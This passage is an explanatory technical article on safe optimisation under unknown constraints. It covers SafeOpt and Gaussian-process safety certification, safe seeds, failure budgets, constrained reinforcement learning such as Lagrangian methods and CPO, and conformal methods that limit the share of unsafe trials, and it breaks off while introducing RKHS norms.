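# Safe optimisation under unknown constraints in black-box optimisation and reinforcement learning

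## The problem and the models used to solve it

Safe optimisation means experimenting to find the best settings for a system when some settings would damage it or hurt someone, and nobody knows beforehand exactly which ones. The problem arises when engineers have no model they trust and must test on the real system, such as a robot, an engine or a chemical reactor. Each trial must show how well a setting performs and also help identify the dangerous settings without anyone trying one.

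For example, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned the controller that keeps a small four-rotor drone, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, at a commanded position. The controller has two gains, which set how strongly it reacts to position error and to velocity. In each trial the drone had to move one metre, and a performance measure computed over five seconds penalised position error, speed, tilt and control effort. Each gain could range from −0.6 to 0.1, giving a grid of 10,000 combinations. The experimenters deliberately included positive gains that were certain to crash the drone. With both gains at their starting value of −0.4, the drone flew badly but stably. More negative gains made the controller unstable, so moving too far in either direction was unsafe.

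Ordinary Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial, with some preference for settings where the model is uncertain. Here, according to Berkenkamp and colleagues, it would have first tried the pair (0.1, 0.1), the corner farthest from the starting gains, which gives an unstable controller. They instead used a modified version of SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries only settings its model certifies as safe. In 30 trials it never tried a pair that fell below the safety threshold, and it finished with gains that gave a fast, smooth response. The threshold was a minimum performance score, used as a substitute for "does not crash" on the reasoning that unstable controllers score badly. The experiment covered only one vehicle and two parameters, so it shows that the approach can work on a real machine but not how often it does.

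### The formal problem

Write x for a setting, f(x) for its performance, g(x) for some measured safety quantity and h for the lowest value of g that the operator will accept. The task is then:

maximise f(x), subject to g(xₜ) ≥ h at every trial t = 1, 2, 3, …

The black-box functions f and g have no known formula, and a trial at xₜ returns only noisy readings of f(xₜ) and g(xₜ). If there are several constraints, each has its own function and threshold, and a setting must satisfy all of them. The difficulty comes from not knowing g. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, point out that if the constraint functions were known, one could exclude the unsafe settings and optimise as usual.

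In a simpler version of the problem, the same function f measures both performance and safety, and the requirement is f(xₜ) ≥ h for all t. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) and the first drone experiment use this version. It is often too crude for robots, because a controller with high gains can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot or demand more from the motors than is allowed, and a performance score will not reflect these problems.

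The definition also does not specify what the noise represents. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2016) require the true, noise-free g(xₜ) to stay on the safe side of the threshold. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, apply the requirement to the noisy value that a trial produced. The true value is what matters if the noise is sensor error. But if the noise comes from wind, the realised value matters, because a gust can push a drone into a wall even when the average flight would miss it.

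Engineers were solving optimisation problems with unknown feasibility constraints long before anyone considered safety constraints. The older problem is easier because a feasibility constraint applies only to the final solution, whereas a safety constraint applies to every trial. Stenger and colleagues illustrate both with a limit on how far a controller overshoots its target. If overshoot only makes a product useless, the optimiser can try bad controllers and learn from them, but if overshoot breaks the rig, it must not try even one. In *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) similarly say that violating a feasibility constraint does no serious harm, whereas violating a safety constraint can break equipment or kill a person. They add that a setting can be feasible but unsafe, or safe but infeasible. Their definition also includes a maximum number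 of permitted failures, which is zero in the strict version of the problem.

There are two common ways to score a search. Regret is the total shortfall from the best safe setting x*, calculated by summing f(x*) − f(xₜ) over all trials, where xₜ is the setting used in trial t. It comes from the theory of bandits, which studies repeated choice among options with unknown rewards, and it suits a system that must perform well while it learns. The other score counts only the setting recommended at the end. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) uses this difference to distinguish its own method, which minimises regret, from the SafeOpt family, which looks for the best setting it can safely reach. The second score suits the drone better, since 30 mediocre flights matter little if the final gains are good.

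### Turning reinforcement learning into a black box

In reinforcement learning, unlike in black-box optimisation, actions have consequences for later actions. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action. The agent tries to maximise the return, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines as the expected sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

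An MDP becomes a black-box problem when the policy has a fixed form with only a few free parameters, θ, which take the place of x. Each evaluation runs one full episode with θ held constant and records the return and the worst value the safety quantity took at any moment. These two numbers serve as noisy observations of f(θ) and g(θ). The worst value matters because a flight that clears an obstacle by a metre on average but touches it once still includes a collision. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2016) therefore suggest using the smallest distance to the obstacle along the whole trajectory.

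This method needs no model of the dynamics. The drone's on-board controller was proprietary, and nobody had equations for it or for the time delays in the system, but the optimiser only had to choose gains and receive a score for them. Stenger and colleagues call the procedure episodic, model-free policy search, and note that it also tolerates non-Markovian systems, in which the present state doesn't contain everything relevant to the future. They say that typical problems have fewer than ten parameters and that tens of experiments may be enough, whereas deep reinforcement learning, which trains a large neural network as its policy, typically needs millions of interactions.

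Treating each episode as a single black-box evaluation discards everything that happened inside it. Each drone trial had 350 time steps, but the optimiser received only one number. It could not learn that a pair of gains went wrong only at high speed, or that the drone had started slightly out of position. The noise term in the drone experiment mostly represented such errors in the starting position, so information about the state was treated as noise. The reduction also limits performance to the best that the chosen form of controller can achieve. It assumes that every trial can restart from roughly the same place, so it does not suit a rover that may drive into a crater it cannot leave. A safe method for the rover has to consider returnability, which is whether the agent can get back to safe states through safe states, and this requires information about the states.

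### Gaussian processes, confidence bounds and Lipschitz constants

To judge an untried setting, a method must carry information over from settings already tried. Most of the methods do this with a Gaussian process (GP), a probabilistic model that gives every setting a mean and a standard deviation for the unknown function. The user supplies a prior, which consists of a mean m and a kernel k(x, x′), a function that fixes how strongly the values at two settings are correlated. Data then update the prior. After a single noisy reading y₁ at x₁, with noise variance σₙ², the posterior at any x has

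mean: μ(x) = m + k(x, x₁)(y₁ − m) / (k(x₁, x₁) + σₙ²)

variance: σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σₙ²)

With more readings the fractions become matrix expressions of the same shape.

In an invented example with one gain x, g(x) is the smallest clearance from a wall in centimetres, and anything below h = 20 is unacceptable. The prior has mean 30 and standard deviation 20, and the noise has standard deviation 10. The correlation between the clearances at two gains a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2), which corresponds to a length scale of 1. One flight at gain 2.0 gives a measured clearance of 60 cm. The resulting posterior is as follows, with confidence bounds β = 2 standard deviations above and below the mean.

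| Gain | Correlation with gain 2.0 | Mean (cm) | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 54.0 | 8.9 | 36.1 | 71.9 |
| 2.46 | 0.90 | 51.6 | 11.9 | 27.9 | 75.3 |
| 3.18 | 0.50 | 42.0 | 17.9 | 6.2 | 77.8 |

A gain counts as safe only if the lower bound on its clearance meets the permitted minimum. Gains 2.00 and 2.46 pass this test, but 3.18 fails, although the best guess of its clearance is more than twice the minimum. The upper bound is highest at 3.18 because so little is known about clearance there. If clearance were also the quantity to maximise, a rule that picks the highest upper bound would therefore have chosen 3.18 and flown the drone straight into its worst corner. Every safe search has to manage this conflict between pessimism about safety and optimism about the objective.

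The reliability of these verdicts depends on the prior and on β. Halving the length scale to 0.5 reduces the lower bound at gain 2.46 to about 13 cm, so the same flight no longer certifies that gain. The drone experiments used β = 2, and Berkenkamp and colleagues concede in the 2016 paper that a constant value roughly limits the chance of failure per trial rather than over the whole run. Choosing β to limit the chance of failure over the whole run requires further assumptions about g, usually a bound on its RKHS norm, which measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel.

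A Lipschitz constant carries safety from one setting to the next without probabilities. It is a number L such that g never changes by more than L times the distance between two settings. Any x near a tried setting x′ is then safe if

l(x′) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h,

where l(x′) is the lower confidence bound at x′. In the example l(2.0) is 36 cm, which leaves 16 cm to spare. If clearance can change by at most 20 cm per unit of gain, all gains within 0.8 of the first one are safe, from 1.2 to 2.8. If L is really 40, the safe distance shrinks to 0.4, and an operator who had believed the lower figure and tried gain 2.8 might find only 4 cm of clearance. So L has to be an upper limit, and setting it generously makes the search slow.

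The original SafeOpt used GP bounds at the tried settings and a Lipschitz constant to reach beyond them. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the constant in 2015 because it was one more thing to tune, and certified settings directly from the GP's lower bound. In the example, their rule gives nearly the same safe range, with gains from about 1.3 to 2.7. The results are close partly because of the numbers chosen, but the kernel also encodes an assumption about steepness. The slopes that are plausible under it depend on the ratio of the prior standard deviation to the length scale, here 20 cm per unit of gain. Dropping the Lipschitz constant therefore moves the steepness assumption into the kernel.

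### Why the search needs a safe seed

Before that first flight, the model's mean was 30 cm and its lower bound was −10 cm for every gain, so no gain was certified, not even 2.0. A method that tries only certified settings therefore could not have started.

This applies beyond Gaussian processes. With no data and no assumption about g at any particular setting, each candidate for the first trial is safe under some constraint functions and unsafe under others, and there is no way to tell which case holds. García and Fernández make the same point for reinforcement learning. An agent that explores at random has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad, so avoiding all such states in a high-risk environment requires outside knowledge. This knowledge usually comes as a safe seed, which is one or more settings known beforehand to be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that in robotics,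 simulation or domain knowledge can often provide settings that are safe but perform poorly. Often a controller already in use can provide the seed.

Other assumptions can replace the seed. If the prior standard deviation in the example were 4 cm instead of 20 cm, the lower bound would start at 22 cm everywhere, and the model would certify every gain as safe before the first flight. This prior is a much stronger assumption than a seed, and it would be dangerous if it were wrong.

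The survey by Kim and colleagues tabulates 18 algorithms, of which 12 need a safe seed. These 12 include every algorithm that it lists as permitting no failures. The other six are four evolutionary methods and two meant for computer simulations that sometimes crash, and the survey places all six among the methods for problems where some failures are tolerable. The table covers a small sample that the surveyors selected, but the split is what we would expect from the argument.

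A seed must also exceed the safety threshold. If the clearance at gain 2.0 were known to be exactly the required 20 cm, the Lipschitz rule would certify no neighbour and the search would stall. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn in the 2015 study that the threshold cannot equal the starting controller's performance, because the algorithm could then never classify nearby gains as safe.

From a seed with a margin, the search spreads outward. If a later flight at gain 2.8 gives a lower bound of 40 cm, then L = 20 extends the safe set to 3.8, and so on until the margin runs out. To say how far this can go, Berkenkamp and colleagues imagine that g is known to within a small error ε on the current safe set S, and define one step of expansion as S together with every x for which some x′ in S satisfies

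g(x′) − ε − L·|x − x′| ≥ h.

Repeating the step indefinitely gives the largest set that a search from this seed could certify, and the best setting in that set is the reachable optimum. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) builds its target by the same kind of repetition, but uses the GP's predictions to determine which settings are certified.

The best setting that a safe search can reach may be much worse than the true optimum. For example, gains from 1 to 4 might be safe, gains from 4 to 6 might crash the drone, and gains from 6 to 8 might be safe again and perform much better. A search that starts at 2.0 and only moves outward through certified gains will never reach the better region. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* avoids this problem by requiring a seed set of safe settings rich enough to learn the constraint from. Its guarantees then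 hold even if the best setting lies in a separate safe region. For a linear constraint, the number of seed settings need only grow in proportion to the number of parameters. A complicated constraint requires more seed settings, which an operator with a single working controller cannot provide.

### Where the methods came from

The statistical side is the oldest. Stenger and colleagues trace Bayesian optimisation to Kushner's work in 1964 and its first use on robot hardware to 2007, when Lizotte and colleagues tuned a robot's gait. That work did not address safety, and Stenger and colleagues credit the drone study with bringing safe Bayesian optimisation into control and robotics. Control theory already had its own long tradition by then. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that control engineers start from a model of the dynamics and derive guarantees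 for known operating conditions, while reinforcement learning starts from data and adapts more easily but lacks formal guarantees.

García and Fernández's 2015 survey divides safe reinforcement learning methods into two branches. The first changes the agent's objective to the worst-case return, a mixture of return and risk, or the return subject to constraints. The second keeps the objective and guides exploration with either outside knowledge, such as demonstrations and a teacher's advice, or a measure of risk. Some of that knowledge works much like a safe seed. For instance, the winning entry in a 2009 helicopter-control competition began its evolutionary search from copies of policies that already flew without error and allowed only slight changes to them.

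In 2021 Kim and colleagues reviewed evolutionary, active-learning, Bayesian and reinforcement-learning methods together under one definition of the problem. Evolutionary computing was among the first fields to address it, with a 2009 method by Kaji and colleagues that used a candidate's nearest tried neighbour to predict whether the candidate was safe. Active learning, which chooses experiments to learn a function rather than to maximise it, produced a safe method in 2015, the same year as SafeOpt. In 2016 SafeMDP extended SafeOpt's approach to Markov decision processes. Kim and colleagues observe that the 2015 survey had assigned safety constraints and the ability to return to safe states to separate approaches, while SafeMDP and its successors used them together.

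The fields started from different ideas of safety. In much of the work that García and Fernández cover, risk means variability in the return, and a constraint may apply only to an average over many episodes. They object that such constrained objectives do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. For example, a drone could satisfy a constraint that its average clearance stay above 20 cm and still hit the wall on its third flight.

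## Choosing what the safety requirement promises

The operator of a safe search must first decide whether a breach means a single unsafe trial, more than a few unsafe trials, or a bad average. The table lists the main promises, roughly from strict to loose. Vₜ is 1 if trial t is unsafe (g(xₜ) < h) and 0 otherwise, and T is the number of trials.

| Promise | Formula | A case it suits |
|---|---|---|
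| No violation in the whole run | P(g(xₜ) ≥ h for every t ≤ T) ≥ 1 − δ | A drone flying near people |
| A limited number of failures | V₁ + … + V_T ≤ B | A drilling machine with a few spare bits |
| A limited share of unsafe trials | (V₁ + … + V_T)/T ≤ α | Film recommendations that a user may dislike |
| A floor on cumulative reward | f(x₁) + … + f(xₜ) ≥ (1 − κ)·t·f₀ for every t | New web pages tested against the current one |
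| A limit on expected cumulative cost | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ ξ | Wear on a robot's joints |
| A feasible final answer only | g(x̂) ≥ h | An aerofoil designed in simulation |

Here δ is the accepted chance of any violation, B is the number of failures the operator can tolerate, and α is the tolerated share. The existing option earns f₀ per trial, and κ is the fraction of those earnings that the operator will risk. In the cost limit, cₜ is the cost at step t of an episode, γ is the discount factor, and ξ is the limit. x̂ is the recommended setting.

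Promises that count violations don't measure how severe each one is. With a required clearance of 20 cm, Vₜ is 1 whether the drone passes the wall at 19 cm or hits it. An operator who cares about the difference has to account for it in h, for instance by setting the required clearance well above the distance at which damage begins.

### Risk per trial and risk per run

Suppose a method limits the chance of a violation to 1% in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 50 trials is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. An operator who wants a 1% risk for the whole run needs a limit of about 0.02% per trial.

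Trials in a safe search are rarely independent, because one wrong assumption about the constraint affects all of them. If each of 50 trials has a 1% chance of violating the constraint, then without independence the chance of at least one violation in the run could be anything from 1% to 50%. It is 1% if violations always occur together, so that one run in a hundred violates the constraint in every trial, and 50% if no run ever contains more than one violation. The expected number of violations per run is 0.5 in both cases.

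The drone experiments used β = 2. With that value, a setting exactly at the edge of the safe set has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe under the model, and 50 independent trials there would have a 68% chance of at least one violation. Settings well inside the safe set are much less risky, but a search has to try some settings near the edge to enlarge the set.

SafeOpt's formal guarantee covers the whole run. However, *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) points out that its δ accounts only for randomness in the noisy measurements. The guarantee also requires the user to supply a correct upper bound on the constraint's RKHS norm, which nobody knows in practice. If the bound is too low, setting δ = 0.01 no longer guarantees a risk of at most 1%.

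Reinforcement learning has the same distinction within a single episode. A joint chance constraint limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode. According to Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this is hard to optimise directly, so some researchers limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. That number is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step, so keeping it below a threshold keeps the probability below that threshold too. However, this can be much stricter than necessary. If a robot enters a danger zone in 1% of episodes and stays there for 20 steps each time, the probability is 0.01 but the expected number is 0.2.

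### When only the final answer must be feasible

Constrained Bayesian optimisation has the loosest safety requirement in the table. It suits designing an aerofoil by computer simulation, where each evaluation may take hours but a bad design harms nobody. The best-known rule for choosing its trials is constrained expected improvement, which Gardner et al. and Gelbart et al. both presented in 2014. *Bayesian Optimisation* (Wang Lin, Ungredda et al., 2025) also credits a 1998 paper by Schonlau et al.

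The rule starts from expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best value so far, f_best, if any result below f_best counts as zero. With a GP model of f this is

EI(x) = (μ(x) − f_best)·Φ(z) + σ(x)·φ(z), where z = (μ(x) − f_best)/σ(x).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The first term rewards a high predicted value and the second rewards uncertainty. A second GP, for the constraint, gives the probability of feasibility:

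PF(x) = Φ((μ_g(x) − h)/σ_g(x)).

The next trial is the setting with the largest product EI(x)·PF(x). If there are several constraints with independent models, their probabilities are multiplied together.

A setting with an expected improvement of 0.8 and a 30% chance of being feasible scores 0.24, the product of the two. A second setting with an expected improvement of 0.2 and a 99% chance of being feasible scores 0.198. The rule therefore picks the first, even though it has a 70% chance of violating the constraint, and would still pick it if its chance of being feasible were as low as about 25%. This is sensible if a failure wastes only one simulation, since the failure also helps to locate the constraint boundary.

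The rule also behaves differently from a safe search when a setting will probably meet the requirement. In the earlier example of a drone near a wall, a gain of 3.18 failed the safety test because its lower bound was 6 cm, below the required 20 cm. Under the same model, that gain has about an 89% chance of meeting the requirement. Constrained expected improvement would therefore reduce its score by only 11%, and would choose it over the certified gain of 2.46 if the larger gain's expected improvement were at least 12% higher.

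The promise of a feasible final answer depends on how the method chooses that answer. Wang Lin and colleagues recommend the setting with the highest product of predicted performance and probability of feasibility. A predicted performance of 10 with a 60% chance of feasibility scores 6 and beats a performance of 5 with a 99% chance, which scores 4.95, so the operator receives a design with a 40% chance of being useless. A rule from Gelbart and colleagues suits anyone who has to build the design, because it recommends the best setting among those whose probability of feasibility is at least some ρ close to one. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule.

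### Failure budgets

In some problems between these extremes, failures are harmful but tolerable. Marco and colleagues give the example of tuning an industrial drill, where a few settings may break the bit but the search may find a way to drill much faster. They object that ordinary constrained methods don't track how many failures are still allowed, so they may fail any number of times. Methods that permit no failures leave the allowance unused and never look for better safe regions separate from the first.

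Their algorithm adjusts the minimum probability of feasibility, ρₜ, that it demands of the next trial. It works with zₜ = Φ⁻¹(ρₜ), the same quantity on the scale of the normal distribution, and updates it by

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + (z_safe − zₜ)·Vₜ/ΔB + (z_risk − zₜ)·ΔB/(2ΔT).

ΔB and ΔT are the numbers of failures and trials still available, and z_safe and z_risk correspond to probabilities of 99% and 1%. A failure raises the required probability of feasibility, and raises it more when few failures remain. While no trial fails, the last term gradually lowers it. For example, suppose the required probability is 10% and a trial fails. With 90 trials left after that failure, the required probability rises to about 18% if 9 more failures are allowed, and to 99% if only one is.

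When ρₜ is 50% or less, the algorithm multiplies its score for each setting by the probability of feasibility, much as constrained expected improvement does, so it can jump to unexplored regions. When ρₜ is above 50%, the algorithm considers only settings whose probability of feasibility is at least ρₜ. Once the budget is used up, ρₜ stays at 99%.

That last rule doesn't guarantee the budget. If each of 50 remaining trials has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of overspending is again about 39%, and the 1% comes from a model that may be wrong. The same weakness appears in the experiments by Marco and colleagues, which allowed 100 trials and 10 failures on two standard test functions, with 50 repeats of each experiment. A run that finished all its trials within budget would have at least 90% safe evaluations. On the six-parameter function, their method averaged 90% safe evaluations, against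 68% for constrained expected improvement, and also found better solutions. On the ten-parameter function, it averaged 28%, against 15%, so typical runs there must have either stopped early or overspent.

A budget and a share are the same promise if T is fixed, since 10 failures in 100 trials is a share of 10%. They differ if the operator extends the run. Another 100 trials at the same share would permit 10 more failures, but a budget would stay at 10, as it must for a workshop that has only 10 drill bits.

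### Trials that return no measurement

Crash constraints concern what the operator learns from a failure, and they can accompany any of the promises in the table. If a simulation stops halfway or a machine breaks, the operator may know that the trial violated the constraint but not by how much. Kim and colleagues describe this with a substitute safety function, which in the present notation is

g′(x) = g(x) if g(x) ≥ h, and −1 if g(x) < h.

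The experimenter sees only g′, and a failed trial may give no value for f either. Stenger and colleagues treat crash constraints as a separate problem from constrained and safe Bayesian optimisation, and criticise earlier reviews for often overlooking or conflating such variants.

The −1 is a label and should not be entered into an ordinary GP as a measurement. If the true clearance was 19 cm, entering −1 would add a false drop of 20 cm, and the GP's smooth curve would be wrong for all the neighbouring settings. Several of the methods that Kim and colleagues review instead use a classifier, which estimates from past passes and failures whether a new setting will pass.

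A strict promise of no failures is still possible if successful trials return a margin. After clearances of 60, 45 and 30 cm, for example, the operator can see that the next step may fall below 20 cm. If successful trials return only "passed", the operator can't tell that the boundary is near until a trial crashes. With only pass or fail labels, an operator who wants to explore beyond the seed would do better to set a failure budget than to promise no failures.

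### Floors on reward

Sometimes the operator cares only about the total reward so far. Wu and colleagues (2016) studied this case, which they called conservative bandits. The method has a default option with a known reward, and it must ensure with high probability that its total never falls more than a fraction κ below what the default would have earned by then.

Suppose a company's current web page earns 100 a day and κ is 0.1. After nine days with the current page, the company has earned 900. The floor on total earnings through day ten is also 900, so the company can try a new page that day even if the new page earns nothing. The method builds up a reserve by using the default, and tries a new option only if the total would not fall below the floor in the worst case that the confidence bounds allow.

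This arrangement suits losses that gains elsewhere can offset. It would be wrong for a medical trial, because a patient harmed on day ten is not helped by nine days of good results for other patients.

### Limits on average cost in reinforcement learning

The safety requirement in reinforcement learning is usually a limit on expected cumulative cost. In an MDP with such a limit, called a constrained MDP, the agent must maximise its return while keeping the expected total cost at or below ξ. The cost might be 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise.

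Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a price, λ. They train the policy on r − λc, the reward minus λ times the cost, and then update the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C − ξ)),

where C is the average cost of the latest episodes and η is a step size. The price rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. The method is popular partly because it is easy to add to existing algorithms. As Wachi and colleagues show, if reward and cost have the same discount factor, the expected total of the combined signal is simply the sum of the two separate totals, with λ as the weight on the cost. Any standard algorithm can therefore train on it.

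If the multiplier λ starts at zero, it rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit. Suppose a drone flies carefully enough only when λ is at least 5, and the step size η is 0.5. The excesses C − ξ must then add up to at least 10 before λ reaches 5. If each update uses 20 flights, that means at least 200 collisions more than the limit allows. A high starting λ would prevent many of these, but it may make the policy too cautious to earn much reward. λ then falls for as long as C stays below ξ.

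Achiam and colleagues (2017) designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to apply the limit at every update. From episodes run with the current policy πₖ, the algorithm estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more reward (Aᵣ) or cost (A_c) the action brings than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. It then looks for the new policy π that maximises the expected Aᵣ subject to two conditions:

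J(πₖ) + E[A_c]/(1 − γ) ≤ ξ and D(π, πₖ) ≤ d.

J(πₖ) is the expected cost of the current policy, so the first condition keeps the predicted cost of the new policy within the limit. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities have changed. It needs to stay small because the estimates come from the current policy and become unreliable far from it. If no policy within this distance meets the cost limit, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces cost.

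Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far the expected cost can exceed the limit after an exact update. The practical CPO algorithm relies on approximations and on estimates from a finite number of episodes, so its expected cost can exceed this bound. Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee for CPO during or after training.

CPO is typical in this respect. The survey tabulates 18 algorithms that learn by interaction under a limit on expected cost. Twelve have no safety guarantee, five have one only after training has converged, and one, DOPE, also has one during training. Of the eight algorithms it lists for a fixed limit at every step with probability 1, seven have guarantees both during and after training, though these rest on further assumptions about the system. The survey also reports that common software libraries mostly implement algorithms for cumulative costs, so someone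 who picks a ready-made tool will probably get no safety guarantee during training.

García and Fernández objected that a limit on the average cost permits individual episodes with a high cost, even after training. A stricter formulation requires the total cost of every episode to stay within ξ, with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues show how to convert that requirement into a limit on each step by tracking how much of ξ remains. If ξ is 10 and the first two actions cost 3 and 4, the third may cost at most 3 (ignoring discounting). To apply this limit, the agent still has to know what an action will cost before taking it.

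### Controlling the share of unsafe trials without an RKHS bound

Zhang and colleagues remove SafeOpt's dependence on the RKHS norm by weakening its safety guarantee. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, keeps the share of unsafe trials at or below a chosen α, whatever the shape of the constraint function. It uses online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows a model's uncertainty intervals according to how often they have recently been wrong.

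The method fits a GP and certifies settings by their lower bounds, as SafeOpt does, but it changes β after every trial. It keeps a running excess, Aₜ, which goes up after a violation and down after a safe trial:

Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ + η·(Vₜ − α₀)

βₜ₊₁ = Φ⁻¹((clip(Aₜ₊₁) + 1)/2).

The function clip limits its argument to the range from 0 to 1, and η is the update rate. The internal target α₀ is a little below α, and is set by

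α₀ = (Tα − 1 − (1 − A₁)/η)/(T − 1).

If the excess reaches 1, β becomes infinite. Only the seed settings, which the operator already knows to be safe, can then pass the test, so the next trial cannot be a violation. The excess can therefore never go above 1 + η(1 − α₀). Since the excess is a running count of violations minus the allowance, this bound also limits the number of violations, and α₀ is chosen to make that limit equal to αT. The proof does not rely on the GP, so a bad model makes the method fall back on the seed settings more often but does not break the guarantee.

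The method adds a safety margin only after an unsafe trial, and soon drops it if the following trials are safe. With T = 50, α = 0.3, η = 2 and a starting excess of zero, for example, α₀ is about 0.28. The first trial has β = 0, so there is no safety margin and the method certifies any setting whose mean prediction meets the threshold. If that trial is unsafe, the excess rises to 1.45 and the next trial must use the seed. If the following trials are safe, β is 1.6 for the third trial, 0.45 for the fourth and 0 again for the fifth.

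In synthetic tests with one parameter, Zhang and colleagues gave both methods a GP whose length scale was three times too long, which made the modelled constraint much smoother than the real one. Over 20 trials, SafeOpt's share of unsafe trials exceeded 10%, although its target was zero, while SAFE-BOCP's share stayed below its 10% target. With a correct model and a correct norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83% of the optimal value, while SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5%. Allowing 10% of trials to be unsafe therefore gained only about 1.5 percentage points when the model was correct, so the case for SAFE-BOCP depends on how likely the model is to be wrong.

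The group also tested two applications. According to a summary from King's College London, SafeOpt recommended too many films that users disliked, whereas SAFE-BOCP kept the share of disliked films to its target. In a chemical reactor problem with noisy readings, SafeOpt met the requirement only when the noise was large, because its intervals widen with the noise. All these tests come from the method's developers, and neither application involved equipment that a bad trial could break.

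Noise also weakens the promise. The method can no longer count violations exactly, so it guarantees only that their share stays below α with probability 1 − δ, and this requires knowing how large the noise can be. It counts a trial as a violation unless the measurement clears the threshold by a margin. For 25 trials, δ = 0.1 and normally distributed noise, that margin is about 2.6 standard deviations. In the drone example, where the noise was 10 cm, a flight would need a measured clearance of 46 cm to count as safe.

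Short runs are a further problem. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for any α above zero, but if α is 1% and T is 50, the allowance is half a violation and the formula makes α₀ negative. The excess then rises even after safe trials, and a single unsafe trial before the retreat violates the guarantee. With η = 2 and a starting excess of zero, the proof works only if αT is at least 1.5, which requires at least 150 trials when α is 1%.

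### Constraints that nobody can observe

All the promises so far require that someone can measure, after a trial, whether it was safe. This isn't possible if safety means doing no worse than an alternative that nobody tried. For example, a doctor who gives a patient a new drug will never see how the same patient would have done on the standard one. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the conformal method to this situation.

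They first collect data from patients on standard treatment and split it in two. One part trains a model that predicts a patient's outcome under that treatment. The other part shows how wrong the predictions tend to be. Adding a high quantile of the errors to a new prediction gives an upper limit, U, which the true outcome exceeds with probability at most ε. The constraint for a new treatment with outcome Y is then

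Y − U + ω ≥ 0,

where ω is the tolerated shortfall. For example, suppose that the model predicts that standard treatment would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, and that only 1% of its errors exceed 6 points. Then U is 16, and with a tolerance of 2 the new drug has to lower the pressure by 14 points to count as safe. Uncertainty about the alternative makes the new treatment meet a higher standard than the prediction alone would require.

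Since U is sometimes too low, some violations go unnoticed. Avery and colleagues compensate by giving the conformal search a stricter target:

α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε).

For α = 5% and ε = 1%, the target is about 4%. If a constraint has four estimated quantities, each with ε = 1%, the target falls to about 1%. By the condition above, the minimum run length then rises from 38 trials to 144.

The patients in the standard-treatment data must also resemble those in the search. If the data come from a hospital with younger patients, Avery and colleagues give more weight to the older patients in the data. The guarantee then depends on the weights being correct, which is a substantial assumption for a method that was appealing because it needed few assumptions.

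They tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction, where they could compute the outcome of the untried alternative, and on film ratings. True violations stayed below the permitted rate, and most of the trials the method counted as violations were safe. Because of this caution, the search often fell back on the standard option at low tolerances and revealed little about any other.

The paper's theorem guarantees that each trial is safe with probability at least 1 − α. The result it builds on, from Zhang and colleagues, limits only the share of unsafe trials over the whole run. The difference matters for patients, because a 5% limit over 100 patients would allow the search to harm five in a row, each with near certainty. Avery and colleagues themselves warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

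## Bounding the unknown constraint from data

To promise that no trial in a whole run will be unsafe, a method needs a lower bound on the constraint function g that holds at every setting it might try. The bound must also hold after every trial, since it changes as data arrive. The full requirement is

P(lₜ(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ uₜ(x) for every x and every t) ≥ 1 − δ,

where lₜ and uₜ are the lower and upper bounds after t trials. The function g is unknown but fixed, because the operator has only one machine, so δ covers only the noise in the measurements.

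### Why a GP's standard deviation is not a guarantee

A band of two standard deviations around a GP's mean gives a much weaker guarantee than this. Under the GP's model, g has about a 95% chance of lying inside the band at any single setting. For ten settings far enough apart that the values of g are nearly independent, the chance that g lies outside the band at one or more of them is about 37%. Each further trial produces a new band, which may fail to contain g at other settings.

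The 95% is also an average over all the functions that the prior could produce. If one drone's clearance falls off near a certain gain much more steeply than it does in nearly all of those functions, the band may miss the true clearance at that gain for almost any set of readings, even though the same band would be right for most other drones. Statisticians call a guarantee that averages over a prior Bayesian. SafeOpt's guarantee is frequentist, which means that it holds for each fixed function.

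SafeOpt therefore needs a band μ(x) ± βσ(x) with β large enough to cover every function whose RKHS norm is within a certain limit.

### The RKHS norm

Every kernel k has its own family of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The simplest members are sums of bumps that have the kernel's shape:

g(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ).

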